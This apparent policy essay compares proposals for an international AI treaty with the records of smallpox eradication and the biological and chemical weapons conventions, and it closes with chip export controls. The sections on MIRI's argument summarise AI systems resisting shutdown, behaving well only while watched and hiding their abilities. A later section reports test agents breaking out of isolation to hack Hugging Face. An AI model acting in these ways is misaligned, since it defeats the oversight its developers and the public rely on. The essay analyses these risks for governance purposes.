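Suppose a laboratory builds an AI system that nobody can control, and it carries a 20% chance of catastrophe as soon as it is running. Persuading the laboratory to shut it down five years later would not undo any of that risk. Retaliation would also be useless, since harm to the state that built the system might not change what the system does. Other states could still deter the builders by threatening to act before the system was finished, but only if they discovered the project in time.

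If the builders could control the system, it would be more like a nuclear weapon, because they would still have to decide what to do with it. Deterrence might then work, unless the system also let its owner disarm everyone else.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, describes a proposal to deter AI projects in this way. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", rival powers would refrain from seeking dominance through superintelligence because each could attack the other's AI infrastructure. The threat would deter states from building a weapon rather than from using it. Iran's case suggests that carrying out such a threat can have a drawback even when the sites are large and known, since the attackers may lose track of whatever survives.

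Hatz also reports that Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues argue the NPT became possible only after the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other and both wanted to stop more states from getting the bomb. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like. The two superpowers reached their understanding when they already had thousands of nuclear weapons, but if building a superintelligence is itself the dangerous act, the major powers would have to reach one before anyone had built it.

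## What happened to agreements that had to reach every state or laboratory?

Smallpox spread without anyone's decision, whereas a nuclear weapon does damage only if somebody uses it. To eradicate the disease, the World Health Organization (WHO) had to succeed in every country, which is the weakest-link problem described earlier. The conventions on biological and chemical weapons face a similar problem, because one hidden programme could defeat their purpose. The WHO campaign eradicated smallpox, but states have seriously violated both conventions.

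### How the smallpox campaign worked

The more severe form of smallpox killed about three in ten people who caught it. Edward Jenner, who developed the vaccine, was already writing about the "annihilation" of the disease in 1801, according to Miller, Barrett and Henderson in *Control and Eradication*. By the 1960s rich countries had eliminated it at home, but travellers kept bringing it back. In 1972 a pilgrim returning from Iraq started an outbreak that killed 35 people in Yugoslavia, which had not had a case for about forty years. The government vaccinated some 18 million people to stop it. That same year, refugees returning from camps in India reintroduced smallpox to Bangladesh, which had been free of it.

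WHO stepped up its campaign against smallpox in 1967, when the disease was still infecting at least ten million people a year. It first planned to vaccinate at least 80% of every population, but in crowded parts of India the virus kept spreading even where most people had been vaccinated. A better method came from Nigeria in late 1966. The American doctor William Foege did not have enough vaccine for everyone, so his team looked for patients and vaccinated the people around them.

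In what became known as ring vaccination, searchers went from house to house with a picture of the smallpox rash, and later offered rewards for reports of cases. They isolated each patient they found, traced everyone the patient had met, and vaccinated those people and their neighbours. They had time to do this because an infected person took about twelve days to fall ill, and vaccination within about three days of infection usually prevented the disease.

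If 100 patients would each normally infect five others and the teams prevent 90% of those infections, the next round has 50 patients, the one after has 25, and the outbreak dies out. If they prevent only 60%, the next round has 200 patients and the one after has 400. Eradication had to reach every country, but the teams in each country could miss some infections in every round, as long as each patient infected fewer than one other person on average.

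Smallpox was also unusually easy to track. It infected only humans, so it could not persist unseen in animals, and nearly everyone who caught it developed a rash that a village child could recognise. Governments could not conceal it for long. Somali officials hid cases in 1976, and over 3,000 people fell ill the next year. Polio is much harder to find because most infected people have no symptoms. The campaign against it began in 1988, and the wild virus was still circulating in Afghanistan and Pakistan in 2025.

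Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, had the last naturally occurring case of smallpox in October 1977 and recovered. Before anyone could declare the disease eradicated, each formerly infected country had to go two years without a case, and independent commissions checked its searches for new ones. The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, declared eradication in May 1980.

Janet Parker, a medical photographer, died of smallpox in Birmingham in 1978 after the virus escaped from a research laboratory in the building where she worked. WHO then persuaded laboratories to destroy their samples or send them to one of two approved sites, in the United States and the Soviet Union. In 2014, workers clearing a storeroom on a US government campus near Washington found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s, two of which still contained live virus. Inspectors could check whether a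 country had smallpox cases because patients were visible, but nobody can check every freezer, even in a country whose government wants to comply.

### Who paid for eradication

The smallpox eradication campaign cost about $23 million a year between 1967 and 1979, according to the Center for Global Development, a research institute. International donors provided $98 million, and the countries where smallpox was endemic provided $200 million. Every 26 days, the United States now saves as much as it contributed to the whole campaign, because it no longer has to pay for smallpox vaccination or treatment.

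Every state gained from the eradication of smallpox. In Scott Barrett's smallpox game, described earlier, each state had a reason to finish its part once it expected the others to finish theirs. Even the Cold War rivals cooperated. The Soviet Union proposed the campaign in 1958 and donated over a billion doses of vaccine, and the United States supplied money and experts.

Money was still hard to find. *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett 2007) puts the benefits of eradication at more than 400 times the costs. Barrett argues that in theory rich countries should have been willing to pay to eliminate the disease in countries that couldn't do it themselves. *Smallpox and Global Governance* recounts that in practice each donor hoped others would pay. The World Health Assembly approved the 1967 budget with only two votes to spare, and Barrett concludes that success was not inevitable. If a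 project with such favourable incentives nearly failed for lack of funds, good incentives alone are not enough to make an agreement universal.

Eradicating the virus also ended most of the cost, because countries could then stop vaccinating and dismiss the people who searched for cases. By contrast, every state must keep observing a weapons ban for as long as anyone knows how to make the weapons.

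### A ban without inspectors

While the Soviet Union was donating smallpox vaccine, its army was developing smallpox as a weapon. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The convention came into force in 1975 and had 189 parties in April 2026, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026). It has no inspectors. Parties send each other voluntary annual declarations, and a state that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

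The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969, partly because it thought them of little military use to a country with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union expanded its programme after signing the ban. Biopreparat, which appeared to be a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise, did much of the work from the early 1970s. At its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. Some Soviet officials apparently believed that the Americans were cheating too, and inspections might have eased that suspicion.

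In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak, but outside scientists could not investigate properly until after the Soviet Union collapsed. Matthew Meselson and his colleagues then mapped where the victims had been on the day of the escape. They reported in *Science* in 1994 that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant, and that animals had died further along the same line. The death toll would probably have been much higher if the wind had blown towards the city centre.

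Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and gave the first detailed account of the programme, which exposed its scale. The British and American governments confronted Soviet leaders privately, and in 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the programme had continued in violation of the treaty. By then the violation had lasted about seventeen years, starting from the day the treaty took effect. Russia let foreign experts visit some of the civilian sites, but these visits stopped in the mid-1990s and never included the main military laboratories.

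### Fifty years of talks about verification

In the 1990s the parties began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks stopped. American officials argued that the inspections would not catch a determined cheat and would expose secrets from drug companies and biodefence research.

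The protocol's opponents had a point that violations are hard to detect, because a vaccine factory uses much the same equipment as a weapons factory, and scientists can destroy a culture and regrow it later from a tiny sample. But a programme on the Soviet scale would have been much harder to hide from visitors than a single flask, so rejecting the protocol because it could miss small violations also meant giving up a chance to find very large ones.

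Without inspectors, the parties cannot settle accusations. In April 2026 Dmitri Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, accused the United States and its allies of violating the convention through more than 300 laboratories around the world. La Nouvelle Tribune notes that he offered no documented evidence. No international body could inspect the laboratories to check his claim.

In 2022 the parties set up a working group to strengthen the convention and put verification back on the agenda. By the end of August 2026 its delegates had provisionally agreed on 93.5% of a draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). That figure overstates how close the parties are to agreement, because the group works by consensus and a delegation can withdraw its agreement to any paragraph if the report as a whole fails. Iran and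 Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the United States questioned references to "legally-binding" verification.

The final session will take place on 7–11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the whole process could implode if the session fails. Even if it succeeds, inspections would not start soon, because on verification the draft mostly sets out what the parties should discuss next. The draft would also create one body for scientific advice and another for technical cooperation.

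### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious group with thousands of members, a lot of money and several trained scientists. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalyptic war and wanted weapons that could kill huge numbers of people. From 1990 the group tried to make botulinum toxin, a poison that bacteria produce, and sprayed the results from vehicles around Tokyo. In 1993 it spread anthrax from the roof of its building in the city. Neighbours complained about the smell, but nobody is known to have died in any of these attacks.

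Later genetic tests showed that the anthrax was a harmless strain used in animal vaccines. The group had probably also failed to produce effective botulinum toxin. Richard Danzig and his colleagues, who interviewed imprisoned members for a 2011 study, found that the leaders chose staff more for loyalty than skill. The scientists had learned from books and papers, which rarely explain the practical skills needed to grow a dangerous organism and turn it into a fine spray.

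Aum's attacks with sarin, a nerve agent, were more effective. One killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994. On 20 March 1995, five members punctured plastic bags of sarin with sharpened umbrellas on the Tokyo subway. Fourteen people eventually died, and thousands more needed treatment.

The group had started building a factory to produce sarin by the tonne, but never got it working properly. It had also destroyed most of its stock in January 1995, after a newspaper reported traces of sarin near its compound. When it learned that the police were about to raid, it made the sarin for the subway attack in a hurry, and the result was impure. Letting the liquid evaporate from bags on the floor was also a poor way to spread it.

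The treaties did little to stop Aum. Japan belonged to the BWC, but the convention gave nobody a reason to inspect a religious compound, and the Chemical Weapons Convention had not yet come into force. Lack of skill limited the group's biological attacks, while fear of the police and production problems limited its chemical ones. The police had suspected the group for months before the subway attack, so an earlier raid might have prevented it.

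### Chemical weapons and the inspectors

Unlike the BWC, the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, has inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Each party declares its weapons and destroys them while inspectors watch. The OPCW also makes routine visits to chemical plants that could contribute to weapons. A militarily useful stock usually means tonnes of chemicals, which gives inspectors more to look for than a culture of bacteria would.

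Eight states declared stocks of chemical weapons, about 72,000 tonnes in all. The United States finished destroying the last of these in July 2023, eleven years after the treaty's final deadline. The other parties could tolerate the delay because inspectors knew where the weapons were and checked that nobody removed them. The UK government's *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties* says that the OPCW has overseen the destruction of all "declared" stockpiles. Stocks that a state never declared are much harder for the OPCW to find.

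Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared 26 sites and about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation took away and destroyed. The OPCW later found that Syrian forces twice attacked the town of Ltamenah with sarin in 2017, three years after the declared stock was destroyed. al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) concludes that the government had either hidden some sarin or started making it again. According to Greengarden's *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020), a helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on a building in Douma in April 2018, killing about 43 people.

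Inspectors had known for years that Syria's chemical weapons declaration contained inconsistencies, but they could not prove how much was missing until the government changed. The OPCW's members suspended Syria's vote in 2021, the first time they had punished a state in this way (AP, 2026), but the government still did not reveal what it had kept. Rebels overthrew President Assad in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors in. They now have more than 100 further sites to visit, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*. In May 2026 they reported finding dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets (AFP, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). Syria then added a production plant and two storage sites to its declaration (Arab News, *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*).

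Any party to the CWC that suspects another of hiding weapons can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in that party's territory at short notice, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within twelve hours. But the accused state can keep inspectors outside the site for up to 108 hours after they land in the country, and it can cover sensitive equipment unrelated to the treaty.

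By 2025 no party had used this right. Greengarden called a challenge inspection "uncharted territory" in 2020, and the OPCW (2025) still reports regularly on its readiness to carry one out. A likely reason for the lack of requests is the risk to the accuser, which may have to reveal secret intelligence. And if the accused state moves a small stock during those four and a half days, an inspection that finds nothing will seem to clear it.

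Sudan has recently given the parties another reason to request a challenge inspection. The United States concluded that Sudan's army used chemical weapons in 2024 and imposed sanctions, and in July 2026 it demanded immediate access for inspectors, according to The National's *US demands immediate inspections of Sudan's chemical weapons and warns of consequences* (2026). Sudan denies the charge and set up its own committee to investigate. The New York Times and The Washington Post have since published evidence that the army developed and produced the weapons within six months. In November the OPCW's director general said that some council members had asked for clarification, a milder procedure than a challenge inspection, but that nobody had given her staff detailed information, according to The National's *Sudan shunned by anti-chemical weapons body amid scrutiny of army attacks* (2026).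 None of this coverage mentions a request for a challenge inspection.

### Did the treaties or the technical difficulty prevent a catastrophe?

Smallpox was eradicated under conditions in which compliance served each state's own interest and local people could see whether it was happening. A secret weapons programme, by contrast, may benefit the state that runs it and escape its neighbours' notice. Yet nobody has caused a mass epidemic with a biological weapon in the half-century since the Biological Weapons Convention took effect, even though the treaty has no inspectors and one of its main sponsors violated it on an enormous scale.

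One explanation is that biological weapons are very hard to make and use. Aum is the best evidence, since it had money, scientists and years of freedom from police attention. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) compares several state programmes with Aum's and finds that practical know-how and good management mattered more than access to materials or published recipes. The chemical record also supports this explanation, because nerve agents are easier to make and both Aum and Syria killed people with them. If inspections were the main thing preventing attacks, one would expect more known attacks under the treaty without inspectors, but there have been fewer.

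But this comparison has problems. Armies may have avoided biological weapons because the weapons act slowly and can infect the side that uses them, rather than because they are technically difficult. Outsiders may also have mistaken a small biological attack for a natural outbreak. And the Soviet Union had overcome the technical problems by the 1980s, so something else, most likely fear of nuclear retaliation, kept it from using its weapons.

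The treaty may also have created some of the difficulty. A state that bans biological weapons at home makes it harder for a group like Aum to buy equipment or hire experts openly. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley finds that secrecy slows a programme because scientists who cannot talk freely to each other repeat mistakes. CBW Events gives the BWC a "major part" of the credit for keeping these weapons rare. That is plausible for the many states that had the skill to build them and chose not to, though some, like the United States, had lost interest before the treaty existed.

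The difficulty and low military value of biological weapons probably did more than the BWC to stop small groups and reckless states, while the treaty helped keep capable states from restarting programmes they had little use for. None of these protections works well against a skilled insider. In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, but he died before any trial, and a scientific review later found that the genetic evidence alone could not prove it.

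Weapons can also become easier to make without anyone breaking a treaty. In August 2026 the chairman of the BWC working group, Frederico Meyer, told delegates about recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses never seen in nature. The first such viruses, announced in 2025, infect only bacteria, and designing a virus is still a long way from producing and spreading a weapon. Meyer was concerned that these abilities are advancing faster than governments can agree on how to control them.

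## Is advanced AI a threat that a single actor could cause?

AI-designed viruses are only one kind of AI risk, and some kinds require many more actors than others. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts these risks by cause. Misuse is deliberate harm by people using AI. Misalignment is when an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Systemic risks, such as mass unemployment, come from the way a whole society uses AI, without anyone intending the result.

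What partial compliance can achieve depends on who is able to cause the harm:

| Risk | Who could cause it | What partial compliance achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control of a superintelligence | One developer | A lower yearly risk, and more time |
| Biological attack with AI's help | One user of one capable model | A delay, until an outsider's model is good enough |
| Large cyberattacks | One attacker, though the damage adds up | Fewer attacks, and time to repair weak systems |
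| Military instability | Two or more rival powers | A lot if all the rivals join, little if one stays out |
| Mass unemployment | Thousands of employers | Relief roughly in proportion to compliance |

Mass unemployment resembles the damage from CFCs in that each company that replaces its staff with AI adds a little to the total. A country outside an agreement therefore does limited harm to workers elsewhere. Governments can also support people who lose their jobs without waiting for other states.

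Military instability arises only between rivals. Scher and colleagues mention AI capabilities that could undermine nuclear deterrence and tempt a state to strike first. An agreement among the nuclear powers could remove most of this danger even if a hundred other states ignored it.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that one person can start a cyberattack, but the damage depends heavily on how well everyone else has protected their computers. For years, anyone has been able to download programs that find software flaws on a scale no human can match. These programs have been used mainly for defense, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor still expect a difficult period for hospitals, schools and power grids.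 Even if only some developers restrict their best hacking models, these institutions get some time to prepare. They can also usually recover from an attack.

A biological attack could be much harder to recover from. Grey and Segerie warn that AI might let one motivated person do what used to require a team of experts. That person needs only one model that will help. If nine of ten capable developers refuse, the attacker can use the tenth developer's model. If that model is eight months behind the others, their restraint delays the attack by eight months. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot take them back.

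*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes keeping dangerous capabilities from terrorists as only a temporary solution, useful because it gives governments time to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on the later steps of an attack, for example by screening orders for synthetic biological material and tracking access to dangerous substances. These measures add to the practical obstacles that defeated Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks, and they work whether or not the attacker uses AI. An AI treaty that does not stop every actor is therefore more tolerable if governments also maintain these defences.

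### MIRI's argument

Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive all of these dangers except loss of control. A superintelligence that escaped its makers' control could permanently disempower people or kill them. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes this case at length. It argues that developers can build a superintelligence with foreseeable methods, that they could not control it, and that nobody else could stop it. If all of this is true, one project anywhere is enough to cause the catastrophe.

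### Could developers build it?

MIRI sees no reason for AI progress to stop at the human level. Within a year, programs for the board game Go went from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the best. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and developers can enlarge an AI by connecting more chips. Once AI systems can do AI research, they could build better successors, which would speed up the research further.

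Narayanan and Kapoor reject this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and expect AI to transform society over decades, because companies have to turn new AI methods into products and their customers then have to reorganise their work around them. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both that AI will spread slowly and that its progress has strict speed limits.

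Go is weak evidence about science or politics, because it has fixed rules and a program can easily play endless practice games. MIRI partly accepts this, conceding that even a very fast mind would have to wait for the results of real-world tests. But the slow spread of AI through the economy offers little protection against this danger. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. A laboratory that uses its own systems for research doesn't have to wait for that either, though its progress might still be slow for other reasons.

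### Could its makers control it?

According to MIRI, developers grow AI systems more than they design them, and nobody can tell what goals a trained system has acquired by reading its billions of internal numbers. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants but gave them a taste for sugar and fat that now draws people to junk food. A system with almost any long-term goal would have a reason to resist being switched off, since it could not reach the goal afterwards.

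MIRI doubts that testing would reveal the problem, because a system might behave well only as long as its makers could stop it. They would then discover the problem too late to correct it.

AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* questions whether an AI with goals has to pursue them without limit. People have goals too, and few try to seize the world's resources to achieve them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to stay in charge, and supervising AI to become a larger part of many jobs. MIRI replies to such doubts that long, difficult projects need systems that keep going despite obstacles, and that companies are trying to build them because they are useful. This answers people who expect AI to remain a passive tool, but it is a weaker answer to AI Impacts, because a system can be persistent and still have limits on what it will do to finish its task.

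MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments act aggressively and soon. Most estimates are much lower. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%. These are opinions about a technology nobody has yet observed, so they are mainly evidence of deep disagreement among informed people.

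If the makers kept control, they would pose a different single-actor threat to everyone else. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) lists concentration of power in a few hands and loss of control as separate families of disasters. Scher and colleagues estimate that between one and ten people might control the first obedient superintelligence, which could give them unrivalled economic and military power. A single project may therefore worry even people who think AI is easy to control.

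### Could anyone else stop it?

MIRI suggests imagining advanced AI as, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people do. They would do about two hundred years of thinking in a week. Such a system could hide its abilities until it was ready, then try several plans at once, only one of which would need to succeed.

Other AI systems might be able to oppose a misaligned one. If ten companies had systems of similar ability, the misaligned system would face opponents that thought just as fast. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that humanity could survive a misaligned superintelligence. A critic in the comments objects that the well-behaved systems would need a defence against every dangerous technology the misaligned one could develop, which is a lot to assume. Scher and colleagues reply to similar proposals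 that some technologies, perhaps including biological weapons, may take few resources to attack with and be nearly impossible to defend against. Even where defenders eventually win, as they might in computer security, attackers could have the advantage for a while.

Governments could also limit what a rogue AI can do. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that many disaster scenarios depend on engineered viruses or similar technologies, so monitoring the equipment that makes them would remove some of the AI's options. Monitoring would also hinder human terrorists, but it can cover only the weapons people have thought of.

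People who hope that AI systems will contain one another assume that at least some of the strongest ones are on the human side. If every company uses similar training methods, all their systems might have the same flaw, just as the laboratories in the earlier example had the same defective air filter.

A partial treaty could also weaken this kind of protection. If careful developers stop and a reckless one continues, the reckless developer's system may eventually have no rival of similar ability. People who believe in mutual containment therefore have a reason to prefer no treaty to an incomplete one. But if MIRI is right that developers cannot control any of these systems, every additional project only adds to the danger.

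### Is one project enough?

MIRI concludes that "if anyone builds ASI [artificial superintelligence], everyone dies". It says this is true whether the builder is a private company or an army, in a democracy or a dictatorship, because the builder would not control the ASI.

Treating superintelligence as a single-actor threat does not require such certainty. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the makers of a superintelligence would lose control of it, and a 40% chance that nobody else could then stop it. Building one would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe (0.5 × 0.4), and no other developer could remove that risk by holding back. In the earlier example of a race between two states, a 20% risk was enough for each state to refrain if it trusted the other to do the same. The argument fails only for someone who thinks one of the two chances is close to zero, and that person would have to justify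 an AI treaty by the other risks in the table.

### About ten companies in two countries

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so one can count only the developers that seem closest to it. Grey and Segerie reproduce a 2025 safety index by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, that graded seven of them. Five are American (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) and two are Chinese (Zhipu AI and DeepSeek). None scored above a D for its plans to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. At least two more Chinese companies, Xiaomi and Moonshot AI, have since released strong models. A reasonable estimate for 2026 is about ten companies, all subject to either the American or the Chinese government.

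Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in May 2026 that publicly available models, including open-weight models that anyone can download and run, were at most a few months behind the best models. They also think a rival state could match the leading models within months.

Cost keeps the number of developers small. At 2025 prices, ten thousand H100 chips would cost over $300 million before any spending on buildings, electricity or staff. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance AI research.

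Catching up is much cheaper than leading. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was close to the best in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. About 500 H100s, worth $16 million, could perform that many in three months if they ran at full speed. (Real training runs are less efficient, and the cost of reaching a given level keeps falling.)

These lags determine how much time a partial halt would gain. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Both estimates are for reaching the current frontier, and it is unclear how much longer superintelligence would take after that.

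Open-weight models make the second estimate less certain, because a developer in a third country could build on a published Chinese model instead of starting from nothing. But a halt that included China would also stop Chinese developers from training and publishing better models.

Counting developers greatly understates how many actors could misuse a dangerous model. A few companies could build one, but once one of them publishes the weights, anyone with suitable computers can use it.

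### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, for example by writing and running programs.) OpenAI had been testing how well the agents could hack, and believed they were isolated.

The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* mentions two further incidents that came to light later, one in May involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, and one in June involving a breach of an Australian government health portal. The Institute warns that similar incidents could go unreported, because the European Union's reporting duty has important limits and American state laws may not suit such cases either.

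None of these incidents was a catastrophe. They affected a small number of organisations, and the agents were far less capable than the superintelligence that MIRI describes.

When the agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI was testing how dangerous they were. The break-in was an accident during work that the company considered responsible, not an attack or a violation of an agreement, so full participation in a treaty and perfect detection of cheating would not have prevented it. A treaty against loss of control therefore has to count honest developers among the actors that could cause the catastrophe, unless its rules stop them from building the dangerous systems at all. The draft by Scher and colleagues has such a rule, which limits how large a model anyone may train, however careful they are.

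## Which states must join an AI treaty, and can they restrain the rest?

A limit on training binds only the developers whose governments accept it. Scher and colleagues expect that if only the United States and China halted, that would gain a couple of years. Critics conclude that a treaty would be pointless unless every state joined, because cautious countries would give up their lead to reckless ones. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which drafted the treaty, replies that "partial adoption is not a deal-breaker".

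Its argument is that a coalition of the United States, China and the states that control chip production could deny everyone else the means to build superintelligence, even without persuading them that it is dangerous. Partial compliance would be enough only if it included these states, though most other governments would not need to join.

### The chip supply chain

American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures about 90% of the most advanced processors, and perhaps only two or three of its plants can run the process that most AI chips use. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the smallest transistors. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate the market for the fast memory that AI chips need.

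A country needs all of these to make a leading AI chip, so its output follows the weakest-link rule. The coalition could stop an outsider by fully controlling a single link, although controls on some links would take longer to work. A ban on new EUV machines would not immediately stop plants that already have them, though these plants would still need Dutch parts and maintenance. South Korea would be the hardest country to do without, because Samsung makes memory and also runs plants with EUV machines.

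Taiwan poses a different problem, because China claims it as a province and would object if it signed as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for Taiwan's nuclear facilities, which the IAEA inspects under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States.

Under the draft treaty, parties could normally buy AI chips from each other, but sales to non-parties would normally be refused. Sales of chip-making equipment, even between parties, would need the consent of every member of the treaty's executive council, which would start with only the United States and China. The rule for equipment is stricter because chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, while a factory could keep producing them long after its government had left the treaty.

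This rule would let the United States keep blocking EUV machines for China even after China had joined. China would get the same veto over Dutch machines going to American factories, but the United States already has more of these factories and could wait more easily.

### What members gain and outsiders lose

States that joined could own AI chips under supervision and use the coalition's computing clusters for permitted work such as medical research. Richer parties would give poorer ones technical help. Monitoring is expensive, particularly while membership is small, so executive council members would fund the regular budget under the draft.

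States that stayed out would lose access to chips and chipmaking equipment. Parties would also ban imports of their AI services and could add sanctions and visa bans if necessary. The draft allows force as a last resort. "Do-not-assist" duties would bind governments and also require each party to make it illegal for its citizens and companies to fund, host, teach or equip forbidden research anywhere in the world.

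Some governments might still dislike the terms. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve every training run above 10²² operations, and only the executive council could amend the treaty. The NPT was unequal too, and most states accepted it because it restrained their neighbours. The AI draft is fairer than the NPT in one respect, because the United States and China would have to give up the forbidden activity themselves.

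### What outsiders could still do

The MIRI Technical Governance Team lists ways non-parties could weaken the coalition. Researchers could take their knowledge to these states, and parties could secretly send forbidden research to laboratories there. Companies outside the treaty would have no compliance costs and could undercut those inside, which would then lobby their own governments to stay out. An outsider might also find better algorithms that partly made up for its lack of chips, though the team thinks a poorly equipped state would need many years to cancel the coalition's advantage this way.

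A single person can take a great deal of knowledge to a country outside a treaty. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, who later ran the smuggling network that supplied Libya, worked for a Dutch company and took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan. The Netherlands belonged to the NPT and Pakistan did not. The team would use the threat of arrest to deter AI researchers from doing the same, and would offer them paid work on safer projects. In the 1990s the United States, Europe, Japan and Russia made a similar offer to former Soviet weapons scientists, setting up a science centre in Moscow that gave them civilian work.

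But a do-not-assist duty works only through governments that have joined. According to *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. If India stayed outside the treaty, an Indian researcher who returned home from California could continue the same work without breaking Indian law.

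*Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* also argues that these countries could build their own frontier models within a few years if they pooled their computers and researchers, although they would need much more investment to keep up afterwards. A coalition therefore cannot ignore Europe, Canada or Japan. They would probably be easier to recruit than North Korea, since they are mostly American allies and depend on the same chip suppliers.

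The MIRI Technical Governance Team wants at least as much participation as the NPT has. That standard alone is low for a threat that a single actor could cause, because four states outside the NPT have nuclear weapons. The team's case depends much more on whether advanced chips are harder to obtain than enriched uranium.

### How well have chip controls worked?

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and smugglers have evaded the restrictions on a large scale. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips entered China illegally in three months of 2025.

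Running at full speed in one cluster, 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations, the draft treaty's limit, in a little over a day. The middle estimate of the number smuggled, 140,000, could do it in two hours. The smuggled chips actually went to many buyers and included weaker models. Even so, smuggling that hardly affects the balance between two rich rivals could be far too much for a treaty that has to stop every dangerous project.

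If China joined the treaty, the chip smugglers' largest customer would be committed to helping catch them, and most of the remaining buyers would have less money. Smugglers could still supply an outsider with some chips, since an H100 fits in a suitcase. They could hardly supply a modern chip factory, because the EUV machines used to make advanced chips are the size of a bus and need regular visits from ASML's engineers.

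China is trying to build that factory for itself. Jeffrey Kessler, who was in charge of American export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, when Nvidia was selling millions. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, which had not yet produced a working chip. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was ordering few of the H200 chips it may buy under licence and was "probably many years behind" with its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. American officials have an interest in describing their controls as effective, but nobody disputes that China is moving towards making its own chips. The longer the United States uses the chip supply chain against China, the more reason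 China has to replace it, which would leave a future coalition without China with less control over chips.

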